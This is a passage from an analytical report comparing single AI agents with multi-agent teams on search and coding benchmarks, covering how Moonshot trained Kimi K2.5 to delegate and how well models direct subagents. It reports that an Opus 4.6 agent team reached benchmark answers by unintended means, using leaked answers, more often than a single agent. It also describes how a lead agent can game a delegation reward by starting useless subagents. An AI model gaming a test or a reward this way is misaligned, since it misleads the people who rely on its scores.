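| | Lead agent with subagents | 86.57% | 1 million for the lead agent, 200,000-token context for each subagent | 17% |
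| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | One agent | 84.3% | 10 million | – |
| | Team of five | 85.4% | 1 million for each agent | 7% |
| | Lead agent with subagents | 88.5% | None for the lead agent, 200,000-token context for each subagent | 27% |

The lead agents decided during the run which subagents to start, so these are autonomous multi-agent systems. In both of Anthropic's versions, the lead agent had no search tools and could only delegate.

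The gain rose from 2.84 points to 4.2 between the two Claude models. But Anthropic also changed its list of blocked websites and its rules for condensing the context between the tests, and it removed the lead agent's limit of 1 million tokens. The larger gain may come from using more tokens, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic has released stronger models since May.

The gain measured for Kimi K2.5 depends heavily on which single agent the team is compared with. Moonshot's team of agents, which it calls a swarm, beat the plain agent by 17.8 points, but a single agent that cleared old material from its context gained 14.3 of those points. This supports the first expectation, at least for the part of a team's advantage that came from having more context windows.

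Newer single agents also make better use of large budgets. Anthropic found that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million did not help Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BrowseComp, but did help Opus 4.5 and 4.6. One argument for teams was that a single agent stops benefiting from more tokens long before the buyer's budget runs out. That seems to have become less true for web search.

On DeepSearchQA, which asks for complete lists of answers, a newer single agent scored higher than an older multi-agent team. The benchmark reports F1 scores, which combine the share of listed answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are listed. Opus 4.6 scored 91.3% alone and 92.5% with subagents. Three months later, Opus 4.8 scored 93.1% alone with a limit of 1 million tokens, compared with 3 or 10 million for the older single agent. Waiting for the newer model would have raised a buyer's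 score more than adding subagents to the older one. However, the settings changed between the two tests, and the gap between the 2026 scores is small.

### Small gaps near the ceiling

With Opus 4.6, the team gained 2.84 points:

- accuracy rises from 83.73% to 86.57%, a relative gain of 3.4%;
- errors fall from 16.27% to 13.43%, and 2.84 / 16.27 = 17% fewer errors;
- on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, the team answers about 36 more correctly.

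The percentage reduction in errors is the most useful figure for someone who has to check or correct wrong answers. It can also make a gain look larger than it is, because when few errors are left, a handful of questions is a large percentage of them.

Chance alone could produce a difference of nearly three points between two scores like these if the systems' results on each question were unrelated. The difference due to chance is probably smaller, since the two systems tend to find the same questions hard. The gain with Opus 4.6 is borderline, the 4.2 points with Opus 4.8 are probably real, and the 1.1 points from the team of five could easily be luck.

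The team of Opus 4.6 agents also reached answers by unintended means more often than the single agent, with 11 newly flagged cases compared with 3. Anthropic reran the team's 11 questions with the leaked answers blocked, and the team still got 8 right, but it marked the single agent's 3 wrong without rerunning them. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the team's answers wrong too, the gap would have been about 2.2 points.

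These gains aren't directly comparable to the 90.2% relative gain that Anthropic reported in 2025, which came from a different test with different models. From a starting accuracy of 83.73%, even a perfect score would be a relative gain of only 19.4%.

### Time saved and tokens spent

The team of five Opus 4.8 agents was a little more accurate than the single agent and took 20% of the time. People set the number of agents and named one as lead. All five saw the full question, had the same tools, and could message one another. The team was neither a fixed workflow, because nobody wrote out the steps, nor an autonomous multi-agent system, because no model could add agents.

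The lead agent that could start its own subagents scored 3.1 points higher than the team of five. The gain may not come only from letting the model choose its own team, because the lead agent had no token limit, while the team of five could use at most 5 million tokens in total. The lead agent had to wait for its slowest subagent, and Anthropic found that the team of five was much faster.

The team of five used more tokens than the single agent despite having half the total limit, because a single agent rarely uses its full limit. On the hardest questions, the single agent could use up to 10 million tokens, while each team member had to stop at 1 million. Some of the time saved may therefore come from the lower limits rather than from dividing the work. Anthropic also calculated the times by assuming fixed token-processing speeds and adding the measured time for tools, so users may see different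 savings.

The time saved depended on the difficulty of the question. The team saved no time on questions that earlier Claude models had always answered correctly, but was typically about three times as fast on questions those models had answered correctly less than half the time. If better models make more questions easy, a team will save time on fewer of them, unless users respond by asking harder ones.

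In Anthropic's test on the program-rebuilding tasks of ProgramBench, three Opus 4.8 agents reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as one agent. The team used more tokens, and the scores had converged by the end of the run. Samway and colleagues found that teams took longer than one agent on this benchmark, but they apparently timed whole runs, while Anthropic compared the time to reach the same score. A team may therefore be worth paying for when a deadline is close, even if its final score would be no better.

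### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to delegate

Anthropic's 2025 research system relied on prompts to tell the lead agent how to delegate. Moonshot instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, gets a score called a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to high rewards.

Kimi Team trained only the lead agent and kept the subagents fixed, using earlier versions of the model. If both had changed, Kimi Team could not have told from a wrong final answer which of them to correct, because a multi-agent system can fail even when most subagents do their work well and succeed even when some do not. To save computing, it started training with small subagents and moved on to larger ones.

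The reward for each attempt was

r = r_perf + a·r_parallel + b·r_finish.

- *r_perf* measures the quality of the final result.
- *r_parallel* rewards the lead agent for starting subagents. Without it, the model tends to settle into doing everything alone, before it has learned to delegate well enough for delegation to help.
- *r_finish* rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Without it, the model can collect r_parallel by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do.

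Moonshot gradually reduced the weights a and b to zero during training. Suppose a starts at 0.2, r_parallel is 1 when the model uses subagents, and b is zero for simplicity. Early on, a failed attempt with subagents earns a reward of 0.2 and one without them earns nothing, so the model keeps experimenting with delegation. By the end, both earn nothing, and delegating increases the reward only if it leads to better results.

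The training also limited each attempt by its number of *critical steps*, a measure of elapsed time. For each stage of the work, this adds the lead agent's steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ).

If the lead agent takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 20, 25 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 critical steps, although the agents took 86 in total. Splitting the 40-step job between two subagents would reduce the count to 26. Adding a 39-step subagent to the original three would leave the count at 41. The limit therefore encourages the model to divide work evenly and finish quickly, but it does not penalize the extra tokens. A buyer who cares more about cost than speed might want a model trained with a different limit.

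Like Moonshot, *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) rewards parallel work. It trains a coordinating model with a reward that combines accuracy, correct formatting, varied and parallel tool use, and efficiency.

### What the training achieved

On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts into a table, Kimi K2.5 had an F1 score of 72.7% alone and 79.0% with its agent swarm, and the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast. On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 3.5 points higher than the best single agent. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, because training directly rewarded parallel work.

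These scores compare a trained lead agent and its subagents with a single agent. The second expectation is about how much the training added, which these scores don't show, because an untrained lead agent with the same subagents might have achieved some of the gain.

Moonshot also chose training tasks that would be hard for an agent working step by step, including broad searches, long documents and large batches of downloads. The prompts didn't include an instruction to work in parallel, but the tasks favored it. A model trained this way may learn to divide the investor's report well but still be bad at dividing a programming job whose parts depend heavily on each other.

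Zhang (2026) surveys the field up to May in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and calls Kimi the clearest public example of a lead agent trained to coordinate others. Moonshot says Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents and its successor, K2.6, up to 300, but Zhang treats these figures as company claims that nobody has independently reproduced. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their coding agents to coordinate. Zhang also found no method that explicitly trains a lead agent to decide when to stop, although failure to stop at the right time was a common problem in Cemri and colleagues' traces.

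### How well current models direct subagents

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as lead agents on 400 tasks of eight kinds. Each lead agent could create subagents during the run and choose a model for each from a shared pool of mostly small, cheap models. It could not use tools or answer by itself, and the researchers hid part of the task's material from it so that its own knowledge would affect the result less.

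The lead agents' average scores ranged from 25.15 for Qwen3-30B to 50.49 for GPT-5.4. Models from the pool scored between 17.87 and 24.41 when they worked alone. These ranges make delegation look very effective, but GPT-5.4 never worked alone in this test, so its lead over the small models could simply reflect a better model. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both roles:

| Task | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 directing subagents |
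|---|---|---|
| Reading many long documents | 16.10 | 40.36 |
| Writing long surveys | 26.19 | 40.50 |
| Reviewing papers from several angles | 65.42 | 78.24 |
| Difficult mathematics | 31.56 | 44.00 |
| Broad web search | 7.01 | 19.05 |
| Treasure hunt game | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| Diagnosing software faults | 3.19 | 2.00 |
| Downloading batches of files | 40.11 | 34.30 |
| *Average* | *23.76* | *33.05* |

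Haiku gained about nine points on average and did better on six of the eight tasks. The largest gain was on reading documents that averaged more than 200,000 tokens in total, where separate context windows are clearly useful. The researchers didn't hold spending equal, and Haiku's subagents could use other models from the pool, so the gain does not come from delegation alone.

The spread between lead agents fits the second expectation. All ten could draw on the same pool, so a stronger model apparently gets more out of the same subagents. But lead agents, though banned from answering directly, can still put their own reasoning into their instructions. GPT-5.4's team scored 82.97 in mathematics, while no pool model scored above 31.56 alone, and some of that difference probably came from GPT-5.4 working out part of the solution.

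Kimi K2.5 was trained to delegate, but its average score of 32.81 ranked ninth among the ten lead agents. It ran the most subagents at once, yet Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer. On the task built from WideSearch, the benchmark on which Moonshot reports a large gain, Kimi scored 12.05 and GPT-5.4 scored 38.67. Kimi was working with unfamiliar subagents in somebody else's harness, so the test doesn't refute Moonshot's results, but it does suggest that a skill learned with one set of subagents may not carry over to another. This is worth checking before mixing models from several companies.

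Lead agents generally scored higher on dividing and assigning tasks than on combining the results when a language model graded their work. Their relative weakness at combining results is a problem for the comparison at the end of the investor's report.

Gao, Jin and colleagues also improved the lead agents without training them, by adding summaries of earlier runs to their prompts. The summaries, written by models, contained reusable procedures, short tips and notes on each subagent model's strengths. GPT-5.4 gained between 0.25 and 6.46 points on the four tasks tested. The summaries from its runs also helped four other models in 14 of 16 model-task combinations. The runs came from the same benchmark as the tests, so the gains may be smaller on new kinds of work.

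Removing the notes on subagent models hurt performance the most. A developer could also write such notes after testing each model once, so a better prompt may provide some of the benefit of a lead agent trained to delegate.
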